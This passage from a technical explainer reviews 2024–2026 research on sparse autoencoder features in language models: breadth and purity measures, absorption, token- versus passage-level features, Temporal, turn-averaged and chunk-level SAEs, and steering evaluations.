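Purity ignores capitalization and leading spaces, and in practice Cho and colleagues also group words with the same stem. They call a feature single-token if its gap ratio is at least 0.3, its purity is at least 0.6, and its top token is a whole word.

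Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, look beyond the strongest activations. Let $A(t)$ be the feature's total activation over every occurrence of token $t$ in a corpus, and let $T_{30}$ be the 30 tokens with the highest average activation. Token concentration is

$$C = \frac{\sum_{t \in T_{30}} A(t)}{\sum_t A(t)}$$

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses entropy instead. If $p(t)$ is the share of the feature's firings that fall on token $t$, the entropy in bits is $H = -\sum_t p(t) \log_2 p(t)$. A feature that fires equally often on $n$ tokens has an entropy of $\log_2 n$.

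The table applies these measures to invented versions of the four cases. The lists have five entries instead of 20 to keep the table short. The last two columns assume that each feature's firings and total activation are spread evenly over its word forms: 8 for "follow", 25 for expletives, 3,000 for German and 200 for baking and tax law.

| Feature | Strongest activations | Gap | Purity | Token concentration | Entropy (bits) |
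|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Follow" | follow 10, Follow 6.5, follows 6, following 5, followed 4.5 | 0.35 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| Expletives | damn 10, hell 9.5, bloody 9, crap 8.5, damn 8 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 4.6 |
| German | nicht 10, und 9.8, der 9.5, wird 9.3, Straße 9 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 11.6 |
| Baking and tax law | dough 10, audit 9.8, flour 9.5, deduction 9.3, yeast 9 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 7.6 |

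The gap ratio uses only two numbers, and its definition allows both to come from the same word. If "Follow" had reached 9.8 instead of 6.5, the first feature would have failed the test without becoming any broader. A gap of 0.3 is also unremarkable. When Cho and colleagues simulated random activations over 20 tokens, only 1% of gaps reached 0.77.

Purity depends on what counts as the same word. Without grouping by stem, "follow" would score 0.4, the same as the expletives. Purity also covers only the strongest activations, and weaker ones are often more varied. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired weakly on other landmarks.

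Token concentration includes weak activations, but its cut-off of 30 tokens makes "follow" and the expletives look equally narrow. It can also make rare features look narrow. In a sample of 64,000 tokens, a feature with a density of 0.02% fires about 13 times, so its concentration is 1 whatever it responds to. Entropy has a similar problem, since 13 firings can produce at most $\log_2 13 = 3.7$ bits.

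None of the measures takes meaning into account. Gap and purity are the same for the German feature and the polysemantic feature that responds to baking and tax law, and the other two measures make the polysemantic feature look narrower. To tell a broad feature from a polysemantic one, someone has to read the examples or trust a label. Measures computed from weights have the same limitation. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) measures how concentrated a feature's scores are across the vocabulary, which requires no corpus but still treats all tokens as unrelated.

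### Features for a single word

Cho and colleagues searched 3.9 million features in six models for single-token features. Examples from GPT-2 small include features for "triangle", "sovereign" and "Manhattan", along with variants of each word. Single-token features made up 1.48% of features in GPT-2 small, 0.47% in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B.

These percentages are easy to misread because they divide the number of single-token features in the whole model by the number of features in one layer. GPT-2 small has 364 single-token features, which is 1.48% of the 24,576 features in one layer but 0.12% of the features in all 12 layers. By the same calculation, Gemma 2 2B has roughly 77 single-token features and Gemma 2 9B has roughly 23. Because the larger models have more layers, the decline is even steeper as a share of all features, from 0.12% to about 0.003%. In GPT-2 small, 331 of the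 364 are in the first layer, before the model has done much to combine a word with its context.

It isn't clear that larger models have fewer single-token features. The SAEs for GPT-2 small have 32 features for every dimension of the activation vector, while those for Gemma 2 9B have fewer than five. When Cho and colleagues varied this ratio from 4 to 32 on GPT-2 small, the share of single-token features rose from 0.8% to 1.48%. Dictionary size could therefore explain a roughly twofold difference, but not the whole tenfold fall. The three models also differ in other ways, including their tokenizers.

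The count depends even more on the definition. Dropping the whole-word rule raises it from 364 to 4,227 in GPT-2 small. Cho and colleagues used a different test for their causal experiments. It ignores activations and selects features whose decoder direction is much closer to one token's embedding (its vector at the model's input) than to any other's. This test finds 2,626 features in Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 77 for the activation test. In the Llama Scope features for Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder test finds 2,872 and the activation test finds almost none.

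### Does the model need them?

Cho and colleagues tested whether the model uses these features by deleting them one at a time. Wherever feature $i$ fired, they subtracted its contribution $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the activation vector and recorded the change in the logit of the feature's token. For comparison, they deleted other features from the same SAE that fired about as strongly. They repeated this in a total of 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE. In 178 of those layers, deleting single-token features lowered the token's logit significantly more than deleting the comparison features.

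The effect is consistent but often tiny. The median change was a drop of 0.0024 for Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope, compared with 0.00006 for the other features, and a drop of 0.37 for Llama-3.1-8B. Features chosen because they point toward a token might lower its logit for that reason alone, so Cho and colleagues compared them with the most similarly aligned features they could find. The difference remained significant in eight of nine layers, although close matches were scarce.

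The decoder test measures whether a feature makes its word more likely to come next, so the result is better evidence of how these features affect the model's output than of how narrowly they fire. For example, one feature that the test assigns to the token "al" has the Neuronpedia label "the word et". It may well fire on "et" and help the model complete "et al."

Deleting the feature for the same word can also have a different effect in another SAE. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, deleting the Gemma Scope feature for "al" lowers the token's logit by 0.38. Deleting its counterpart in a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the average number of active features per token instead of the number on each token, lowers it by 2.72. Deletions in the two SAEs disrupted the same number of later layers for 93% of code and mathematics tokens, but for only 29% of function words.

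In Llama Scope, the token kept roughly its previous rank after a deletion for 96% to 98% of features, compared with 62% to 71% for Gemma Scope on the two Gemma 2 models, so other features in Llama Scope seem to carry the same information. But the two collections cover different models, so the difference might come from the models themselves.

Comparisons within one model show that the activation function alone can't explain the difference in how much damage deleting a feature does. Across 627 pairs of features for the same token, deletion did more damage in BatchTopK SAEs than in Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs. But in a more controlled comparison, with the same layer and dictionary size, deleting JumpReLU features did more damage than deleting TopK ones. Cho and colleagues suspect other parts of the training recipe. Researchers who find that a feature matters in one SAE therefore still need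 to test its counterpart in another.

### When the label is broader than the feature

A label can name a broad concept even when the feature mostly responds to a word or two. Cho and colleagues matched a Gemma Scope feature to "operatorname", a command in the typesetting language LaTeX. Neuronpedia labels this feature "mathematical operators and functions", while the label for the matching BatchTopK feature is "the string operatorname". Among the single-token features in GPT-2 small, 36% have a label that doesn't include the word itself.

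Ma and colleagues tested this problem on features that supposedly represent reasoning. Researchers often find such features by comparing step-by-step reasoning with ordinary text and keeping the features that fire much more on the reasoning. But reasoning text also contains more words like "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature that responds to one of those words would also be kept.

For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, researchers took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary text. They found the tokens that activated each feature most, inserted a few of them into ordinary text, and measured how much the feature's activation rose. In the main experiments, on Gemma 3 models and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, 45% to 90% of the features responded at least weakly, and 23% to 66% showed a large effect. In Gemma 2, only 1% to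 8% of the features showed a large effect, and about half showed no meaningful effect.

The test scored each feature on its strongest response to several ways of inserting the words, which makes a positive result more likely. It also doesn't measure breadth. A positive result shows that a few words are enough to activate the feature without the supposed concept, but the feature may also respond to many others. For example, inserting "nicht", "und" and "der" into English text would probably activate a German feature, which responds to a very wide range of words.

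Token concentration measures how much of a feature's activation falls on a small set of tokens. Depending on the configuration, 30% to 78% of the candidate features had more than half of their activation on 30 tokens. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the figure was 30% with a dataset of mathematics problems and 73% with a dataset of general questions. A feature's apparent breadth can thus depend on the corpus, though the two datasets also produced different sets of candidates.

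For features that didn't respond to inserted words, Ma and colleagues had a language model look for counterexamples. The model wrote ordinary text that activated the feature, and reworded reasoning text to keep its meaning while removing almost all of the activation. None of the 248 features they examined this way in the main experiments met their standard for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to a formal academic style. The standard is strict because it requires a single feature to stay active when the text is reworded, and a model could represent reasoning with many features together.

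They also offer a reason why an SAE might represent cue words rather than reasoning itself. Suppose reasoning text adds a component of size 1 along the direction for a cue word, and another component of size 1 spread randomly over 900 other directions, which represent the many ways to phrase an argument. If the dictionary directions are perpendicular, an L1 penalty shrinks every component by a fixed amount, say 0.1, and removes any smaller than that. The cue shrinks only from 1 to 0.9, but the other components have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{900} \approx 0.03$, so nearly all of them disappear. By Ma and colleagues' formula, at most about 0.3% of their combined squared size survives. Real SAEs are more complicated, but the example shows how a penalty on activity can lead an SAE to represent a word rather than the behaviour that accompanies it.

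For elicitation, the text to write depends on what the feature responds to, which may differ from its label. If a feature labelled "careful reasoning" actually responds to the word "wait", a well-reasoned passage without that word may not activate it, while unrelated text containing the word might.

### Dictionary size, splitting and absorption

A concept that has one feature in a small dictionary often splits into several narrower features in a large one, which is called feature splitting. A "mathematics" feature might become "algebra" and "geometry" features. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate features for commas and question marks with no feature for punctuation in general. Small dictionaries instead tend to merge features, and the merging gets stronger as the dictionary shrinks, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). Breadth therefore depends partly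 on the dictionary size chosen before training.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting in features that detect a token's first letter, because the right answer is known for every token. In the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, they found one feature for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". To detect such splits, they trained a classifier on the most useful feature for a letter and then on the two most useful. If adding the second feature clearly improved the classifier, the concept had probably split. Splits like this do little harm, because both parts are easy to recognise.

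Absorption is harder to notice. In layer 3, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that fires on tokens that start with "s", but not on "short". A feature for the word "short" fires there instead and carries the information about the first letter. Its decoder direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly the same amount of that direction to the vector. Deleting it damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than deleting any other feature. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, deleting it no longer had a significant effect.

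A small calculation shows why training leads to this. Let $g$ and $s$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $g$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $s$ is the direction for the rest of the meaning of "short". The vector for "short" is $g + s$.

| Dictionary | Active features on "short" | L1 penalty on "short" |
|---|---|---|
| One feature for $g$ and one for $s$ | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| One feature for $g$ and one for $(g+s)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1 | $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ |

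Both dictionaries rebuild the vector perfectly, and both need one feature for a word that only has the $g$ part. The second is therefore sparser overall, as long as the encoder learns to keep the general feature off for "short". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns that comparing dictionaries within a simple family doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary absorbs. The experiments are more convincing, since Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

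The absorption rate is the share of tokens on which a simple classifier trained on the model's activations identifies the letter correctly, but the letter's own features don't fire and another feature clearly represents the letter instead. The rate rises with dictionary size and with sparsity, and the averages reach about 0.35. This is probably an underestimate, since the definition excludes cases where the main feature fires weakly or several features represent the letter together.

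*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) treats splitting and absorption as two versions of the same thing. Both replace a general concept and its special cases with categories that never overlap. In absorption, one category covers whatever the other features don't, such as all female names except Lily.

Maximum activating examples contain only text on which a feature fires, so they can't reveal the words it misses. A feature for words that start with "s" can seem to cover all of them even if it doesn't fire on "short" because a more specific "short" feature fires instead, which is called absorption. To measure the general feature's breadth, a researcher has to list the words that should activate it and check each one. Absorption also affects steering, since clamping the "short" feature pushes the model slightly toward other words that start with "s".

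### Features that share a concept

Some concepts belong to a group of features that fire together. Clarke and colleagues looked for such groups by measuring how much the tokens that activate two features overlap. If feature $i$ fires on $N_i$ tokens, feature $j$ on $N_j$, and both on $N_{ij}$, their score is

$$J_{ij} = \frac{N_{ij}}{N_i + N_j - N_{ij}}$$

The overlap between two features is the number of tokens on which both fire, divided by the number on which at least one fires. If one feature fires on 100 tokens and another on 80, with 60 shared, their overlap is $60/120 = 0.5$. Linking features by overlap and then removing the weak links leaves many features on their own and some in small clusters.

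One cluster of features in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B fires on the word "of" in phrases such as "one of", "some of" and "all of". One feature is active in every case, and the others indicate the quantity. The "some of" feature is stronger than the "all of" feature on "many of", but weaker on "almost all of". Each feature is very narrow when measured by the number of tokens it fires on, but their relative strengths represent a scale of quantities.

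Studying features as a cluster can also change how we interpret one of them. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Clarke and colleagues found seven features for the days of the week and an eighth that, judging by its strongest examples, looks like a second feature for Tuesday. But it also fires on other days, and when it fires together with the feature for one of them, it indicates that there is no space before the word.

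These examples were found by hand, so they don't show how much of a typical dictionary consists of such clusters. Clusters become smaller and rarer as dictionaries grow. Clamping only one member of a cluster gives the model only part of the concept. In the quantity cluster, clamping the "some of" feature on without the feature that normally accompanies it would produce a combination that rarely occurs in ordinary text.

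## Token-level and passage-level features

A feature's locality is how much its activation concentrates on single tokens. Graham and colleagues graded features by hand on a scale from local, where a feature activates sharply on single tokens, to global, where its activation can spread over a whole paragraph. Dividing a feature's mean activation over a text by its maximum roughly measures locality. In a text of $T$ tokens, this ratio is $1/T$ if the feature fires on only one token and 1 if it fires equally strongly on all of them.

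A question-mark detector is about as local as a feature can be. A feature for questions that begin with "Why" is between local and global, since it can activate at "Why" and stay active until the question ends. A feature for French can stay active for pages. Even a global feature may be inactive at the start of a passage, because its activation depends only on the text so far. If a French text begins with "Paris", that word doesn't show which language will follow.

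### Locality, breadth and abstractness

Locality is different from breadth. A feature for plural nouns would respond to thousands of words with unrelated meanings, but only to one token at a time. A feature that stays on throughout the text of one software licence would be global but very narrow in meaning. It would still score high on vocabulary diversity because it fires on every word in the licence, so this measure tends to make global features look broad.

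A feature for a passage-level concept need not fire throughout the passage. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) reports that conceptual features in ordinary SAEs commonly fire at scattered positions. For example, a feature for sarcasm might fire on four words in a paragraph. The paper also cites evidence that the model's vector at a full stop contains summary information about the preceding sentence. A feature that depends on this information would describe the whole sentence but fire on one token.

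### Maximum and mean activation

Suppose the text is "Pourquoi est-il parti ? Je ne sais pas." ("Why did he leave? I don't know."). A tokenizer might split it into ten tokens: "Pourquoi", "est", "-il", "parti", "?", "Je", "ne", "sais", "pas" and the full stop. The activations in the table are invented, and the "Why" feature also responds to "Pourquoi".

| Feature | Activation on each token | Maximum | Mean | Mean ÷ maximum |
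|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question mark | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| "Why" questions | 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 2.5 | 0.42 |
| French | 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.88 |

The question-mark feature ranks first by maximum activation and last by mean activation, while the French feature ranks last by maximum and first by mean. Dividing each feature's activation by its highest recorded value puts the features on a common scale but doesn't remove the difference. If the question-mark feature reaches its highest recorded value on one token in a ten-token passage and is zero on the rest, its normalised mean is 0.1. Adding ten tokens without a question mark would halve that mean and leave the maximum unchanged.

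The choice between mean and maximum activation also affects which texts score well on a feature. The text with the highest mean for the question-mark feature may be a row of question marks. With the maximum, a text can score well on the French feature because of one strongly activating word, even if the rest is in English. Graham and colleagues mainly used the maximum.

### Why training on single tokens favours local features

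The loss of an ordinary SAE has a separate term for each token, so shuffling the activation vectors would leave it unchanged. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows that this amounts to assuming that features are independent from one token to the next and that the number of features needed per token follows the same distribution throughout a text. The loss is the same whether a French feature stays on or flickers on and off, as long as the SAE reconstructs the vectors equally well with equally few features.

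The SAE training objective doesn't itself favour local features, and ordinary SAEs do learn some global ones, such as features for a language. Der and colleagues suggest that SAEs learn mostly local features because much of a token's vector has to represent the token's position and what comes next. If so, token-level features reduce reconstruction error the most and take up most of the few features that can be active at once. Ma and colleagues looked for reasoning features and found features for cue words, which fits this account.

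Another possibility is that language models simply contain little passage-level information. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, consider this less plausible, and Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, give evidence against it. They measured how long a model's activation vector stays aligned with a feature's decoder direction after the feature fires. If $p_i(t) = d_i \cdot x_t$ is the vector's component along that direction at token $t$, the feature's persistence after $\tau$ more tokens is

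$$R_i(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p_i(t+\tau) \mid f_i(x_t) > 0\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p_i(t)\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,p_i(t) \mid f_i(x_t) > 0\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p_i(t)\,]}$$

Suppose the component averages 1 over all tokens, 5 on tokens where the feature fires, and 3 on tokens ten positions later. Then $R_i(10) = (3-1)/(5-1) = 0.5$, so half of the initial rise remains.

In Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160M, persistence varied widely between features. It decayed faster in texts that Luo and colleagues assembled from sentences of different documents, so persistence depends partly on the continuity of the document. A feature's earlier activations also helped reconstruct later vectors, but only within the same document.

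The vector can still have a raised component along a feature's direction after the feature's activation has dropped to zero, so high persistence doesn't mean that the feature keeps firing, and a feature can look more local than the information it represents. Some of the persistence could also come from related features whose directions overlap. Either way, the vectors contain information that lasts beyond a token, and an ordinary SAE has no particular reason to represent it with features that fire steadily.

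### Temporal SAEs: matching neighbouring tokens

Bhalla and colleagues change the loss so that some features have a reason to be steady. Their Temporal SAE still takes one token at a time, but the first 20% of its dictionary is reserved for high-level features. These have to reconstruct the vector on their own as well as together with the rest, an arrangement borrowed from Matryoshka SAEs, which train smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. The full loss is

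$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t^{H} \rVert_2^2 + \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}$$

where $\hat{x}_t^{H}$ is the reconstruction from the high-level features alone. The last term is a contrastive loss, which compares each token with its predecessor and with unrelated tokens. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the high-level activations of token $i$ in a batch of $N$, let $z_{t-1}^{(i)}$ be those of the token just before it, and let $s$ be cosine similarity. One half of the contrastive loss is

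$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})}$$

and the other half starts from the earlier token instead. The loss is low when a token's high-level activations resemble those of its own predecessor more than those of other tokens' predecessors. In a batch of two, a token with a similarity of 0.9 to its own predecessor and 0.1 to the other one contributes about 0.37. If the high-level features were the same on every token, both similarities would be 1 and the contribution would rise to $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The SAE therefore can't reach a low loss just by keeping its features constant.

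Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 features and an average of 20 active per token. On Gemma, the Temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance, the same as a Matryoshka SAE and one percentage point less than a BatchTopK SAE. To measure smoothness, they divided each feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens by the change in the activation vector, so a lower score means a smoother feature. The high-level features scored 0.10 and the others 0.15, but the dictionary as a whole scored 0.13, the same as the BatchTopK SAE. The new loss seems to have separated the features into a smoother group and a less smooth one without making the average feature smoother.

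The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the SAE activations for exam questions. The classifiers trained on the Temporal SAE were better at recognising a question's subject and which question a token came from than those trained on either of the other two SAEs. They were about as good at recognising parts of speech.

What the features represent depends on which token the contrastive loss pairs with the current one. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced the previous token with a random one from up to about 25 positions back, on Pythia, accuracy at identifying the question rose by 11 points and accuracy on parts of speech fell by 10. Replacing the contrastive loss with a plain penalty on the difference between neighbouring tokens lowered accuracy on subjects by 7 points and on questions by 10.

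Luo and colleagues object that someone has to decide in advance how many features should be high-level. Their Persistent SAE gives each feature a running state,

$$h_i^{(t)} = \lambda_i\, h_i^{(t-1)} + (1 - \lambda_i)\, a_i^{(t)}$$

where $a_i^{(t)}$ is the feature's activation on the current token, and training sets $\lambda_i$ separately for every feature. (This $\lambda_i$ has nothing to do with the sparsity weight.) A state with $\lambda_i = 0.9$ halves in about 7 tokens and one with $\lambda_i = 0.99$ in about 69. Most features learned short timescales, and only a small tail learned long ones. A classifier that used the slowest features predicted a text's subject nearly as well as one whose features the researchers had chosen using the subject labels. Passage-level information may therefore need much less than a fifth of the dictionary.

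### Steering with Temporal SAEs

Bhalla and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with 30 features from their Temporal SAE and with roughly corresponding features from two Matryoshka SAEs, one of their own and one from Neuronpedia. They tried nine strengths between 10 and 15,000. A language model graded each output from 0 to 3 for whether it contained the concept and, separately, for coherence. The Temporal SAE had the best trade-off between the two scores.

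The examples suggest that Temporal features also work across a wider range of steering strengths than Matryoshka features. At all three strengths shown, a Temporal feature for medical case reports made the model continue the prompt "We find" with a plausible case report. A Matryoshka feature for medical research produced text about physics at the lowest strength, a sentence about urinary infections at the middle one, and "25" repeated over and over at the highest.

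One proposed explanation is that steering usually forces a feature on at every token, which is close to how a global feature normally behaves. This is plausible, since hardly any text would activate a question-mark feature at every token, and a model forced into that state may well repeat one token.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate this explanation, because it compares dictionaries rather than high-level and low-level features within the Temporal SAE. The paper's notation puts the high-level features first, so in a dictionary of 16,384 they would be numbered up to about 3,277. Seven of the 29 steered Temporal features that the paper lists have higher numbers, including those for vaccines and smells. If the numbering follows the notation, these seven "high-level" features were low-level. Some of the others have labels that suggest they detect particular words, such as "words related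 to Colorado or colon".

The features also match only loosely. The Neuronpedia SAE's counterpart to the Colorado feature is about Ohio. The grader judged each output against the label from the SAE that was used to steer it, and the Neuronpedia labels are much more specific. An output about cold weather would fit the Temporal label "cold temperatures" but not its Neuronpedia counterpart, which is about heating processes and temperature changes in materials. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that this may have lowered the Neuronpedia SAE's scores. The comparison with their own Matryoshka SAE is fairer because its labels are closer to the Temporal ones.

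### Turn-averaged SAEs: training on a whole turn

Der and colleagues change the SAE's input and leave its architecture alone. They take a turn in a conversation, meaning one message from the user or the assistant, and average the activation vectors of all its tokens:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \bar{x} - \text{dec}(\text{enc}(\bar{x})) \rVert_2^2$$

Averaging over tokens works like a low-pass filter, which keeps slow variation in a signal and removes fast variation. If every token in a 100-token French reply has a component of size 1 along a French direction, so does the mean. If only one token has a component of size 1 for a question mark, the mean has a component of 0.01. A concept that appears with the same size at ten scattered tokens has a component of 0.1 in the mean, so averaging weakens it much less than a single-token detail. Unlike the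 contrastive loss, averaging doesn't require neighbouring tokens to be alike.

The turn-averaged SAE was trained on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, using about 1.6 million assistant turns. It has 32,768 features, with an average of 128 active. For comparison, an ordinary SAE was trained on the individual tokens of the same turns. In one example, a reply wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. On this reply, the turn-averaged SAE had active features for incorrect answers to digit puzzles and for confidently stated errors. The ordinary SAE had active features for digits and arithmetic but none for the mistake.

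Der and colleagues ran two tests on 2,000 new turns and found that the abilities they measured conflicted. In the first test, a language model used a list of feature labels to pick the right turn out of ten. In the second, it received a 24-field summary of a turn, covering things like topic, tone and intent, and chose which of two lists of labels described the turn more completely. The lists for the ordinary SAE contained the features with either the highest maximum activation over the turn or the highest sum, which gives the same ranking as the mean within one turn.

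| Features | Picked the right turn out of ten | Average win rate for completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, by maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| Ordinary SAE, by sum | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| Turn-averaged SAE | 73.9% | 87.9% |

The features with the highest maximum identify a text best because they respond to its rare details, which averaging removes. It is less clear whether the maximum or the sum describes a text more fully. The maximum did better in this table, but the sum did better when the judge ranked all the lists at once and when the researchers compared labels with summaries numerically.

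The advantage in completeness depends on the labels and on the judge. The model that wrote the labels saw whole turns for the turn-averaged SAE but individually marked tokens for the ordinary one, so the turn-averaged labels were more likely to describe whole turns. Across different judges and prompts, the turn-averaged features' average win rate ranged from 49% to 83%. Der and colleagues attribute the 49% to one judge that became unreliable when they supplied the start of its answer. The numerical comparison also slightly favoured the turn-averaged features (0.663 against 0.647 for the ordinary SAE by sum).

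A turn-averaged SAE reconstructs individual tokens worse than predicting zero every time would, with a squared error 1.8 times the squared size of the vectors. Der and colleagues therefore trained a nested SAE, in which half of the features have to reconstruct the turn's mean while the whole dictionary reconstructs each token. Its error on tokens was 0.167, against 0.162 for the ordinary SAE. But its features won only 31.5% of the comparisons for completeness when ranked by sum, so combining the two kinds of feature in one dictionary lost much of the benefit.

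These experiments provide little evidence about steering. Der and colleagues added decoder directions at every token of a turn only to check whether a feature at one layer affected features at later layers as they had estimated. They didn't test whether the model's replies changed in the intended way. Clamping these features would also be awkward, since the SAE can't give a sensible current value for a single token.

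### Chunk-level SAEs: predicting the next passage

*Beyond Token Scale* applies averaging to ordinary text and adds a second idea. Its SAEs take the mean vector $\mu_A$ of a chunk, a continuous stretch of 32 to 512 tokens. Mean-Chunk reconstructs that mean. Cross-Chunk tries to predict the mean $\mu_B$ of a neighbouring chunk in the same document, and the other way round:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \lVert \mu_A - \hat{y}(\mu_A) \rVert_2^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left( \lVert \mu_B - \hat{y}(\mu_A) \rVert_2^2 + \lVert \mu_A - \hat{y}(\mu_B) \rVert_2^2 \right)$$

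Here $\hat{y}$ denotes encoding followed by decoding. The language model processes the two chunks separately, so information from one can't leak into the other. A mean still contains traces of frequent words and formatting, which Mean-Chunk has to reconstruct. Those details help Cross-Chunk only if they recur in the neighbouring chunk, whereas a shared subject nearly always helps. A third version, Joint-Chunk, does both tasks.

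The researchers trained all three on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, along with a BatchTopK SAE and a Temporal SAE. Each had 65,536 features, with an average of 128 active, and was trained on one billion tokens of text. A language model judged 1,000 random features from each dictionary by reading ten passages that strongly activated each feature. It classed 34.8% of the Mean-Chunk features as high-level, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK and 16.8% for the Temporal SAE. By this test, the Temporal SAE's contrastive loss didn't increase the share of high-level features.

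Chunk-level features also did better at matching passages that share few words. Given one chunk, Cross-Chunk ranked another chunk from the same document among the top five of 749 candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE.

The researchers tested whether SAE features could detect backtracking, where a text revises an earlier decision after meeting an obstacle. For each SAE, they chose one feature that separated backtracking from other text and set a threshold that at most 5% of ordinary documents exceeded. They then had a language model rewrite 100 backtracking passages without cue words such as "wait". Mean-Chunk's feature detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while the features of the two token-level SAEs each detected under 5%. Up to 5% of ordinary documents also pass the threshold, so the token-level features did no better than chance.

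The rewriting deliberately put the token-level SAEs at a disadvantage by also removing the words on which their chosen features had fired. The stated justification is that real examples of reasoning often lack such words. That is reasonable for someone searching for examples, but the 66% is the best case, not a typical one. A broader score, covering five kinds of reasoning, averages how often a feature detects the reasoning without the cues and how often it stays silent when the cues appear without the reasoning. BatchTopK scored 46.6%, the Temporal SAE 25.9%, and three versions of Joint-Chunk between 59.2% and 64.0%. A feature that never fired would score 50%, so the Joint-Chunk features are clearly better but far from reliable.

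Averaging a token-level SAE's activations over a passage is no substitute for a passage-level SAE. Averaging BatchTopK's activations over 128-token chunks and resetting the threshold lowered its feature's detection rate on the original backtracking passages by 31 percentage points, although cue words caused fewer false detections.

For steering, they added the decoder direction of each of 1,000 features per dictionary at every token and generated up to 32 new tokens. A language model rated from 0 to 100 how far the output had moved toward the feature's label ($C$) and how much coherence it had kept ($H$), which gave the score

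$$s = C\left(0.7 + 0.3\,\frac{H}{100}\right)$$

Mean-Chunk had the highest average, but the average uses only each feature's best score among at least five strengths. It therefore measures what a feature can do at the right strength, and can't be used to test Bhalla and colleagues' claim that passage-level features tolerate a wider range of strengths. Taking the best of several noisy ratings also inflates every dictionary's score. In addition, the scoring gives little weight to coherence. Unchanged output scores 50. A severely degraded output dominated by the concept ($C = 100$, $H = 25$) scores 77.5, while a fully coherent output that clearly moves toward the concept ($C = 75$, $H = 100$) scores 75.

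The labels may matter even more, because the model that wrote them was told to describe what whole 128-token passages had in common and not to look for a trigger word. A token-level feature for "wait" might therefore have the label "stories about travel delays". If steering with it made the model write "wait", the judge would rate the text as little closer to the label. The same instructions suit chunk-level features well, since those features respond to whole passages.

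### Better features or different dictionaries?

In both steering comparisons, the SAEs trained using information from beyond a single token steered better. But changing the training changes every decoder direction, including those of features that are still local, as well as which concepts have a feature and how easy the features are to label. Any of these changes could explain the better steering.

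One result in *Beyond Token Scale* suggests that locality is not the whole explanation. Cross-Chunk's features were the most persistent (they had the strongest tendency to fire in both of two neighbouring chunks), yet Mean-Chunk had the best steering score. Cross-Chunk's decoder learns to predict a different passage, which may make its directions less suitable for editing the current one.

Researchers could test this directly by sorting the features of a single dictionary by their ratio of mean to maximum activation, labeling them all by the same method, and steering with each over the same range of strengths. They could also steer with local features only at positions where those features might naturally fire. If local features then worked as well as global ones, the problem would be forcing features on at every token. None of these papers reports such a test, so there is better evidence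 for the dictionaries than for passage-level features themselves.

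## How to search for text that activates a chosen feature

A search for text that activates a feature needs a single score for comparing texts, such as the feature's highest activation on any token or its activation on the last token. The goal is to find text $t$ that a person could plausibly write and that has a high score $f(t)$.

### Why text is harder than images

The same search is much easier for a vision model. An image is a list of numbers, so a computer can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the feature's activation, adjust every pixel slightly to increase it, and repeat. *SALVE* (2025) does this for SAE features. It starts from random noise and maximises the activation minus two penalties, one for large pixel values and one for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels.

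A search can't change text gradually, because no token lies one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog". It can gradually adjust the tokens' embeddings, as if they were pixels, and then replace each one with the nearest real token, but *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) warns that the resulting text may hardly activate the target feature. Trying every text is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{56}$ texts of 12 tokens.

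### Reading examples and asking a language model

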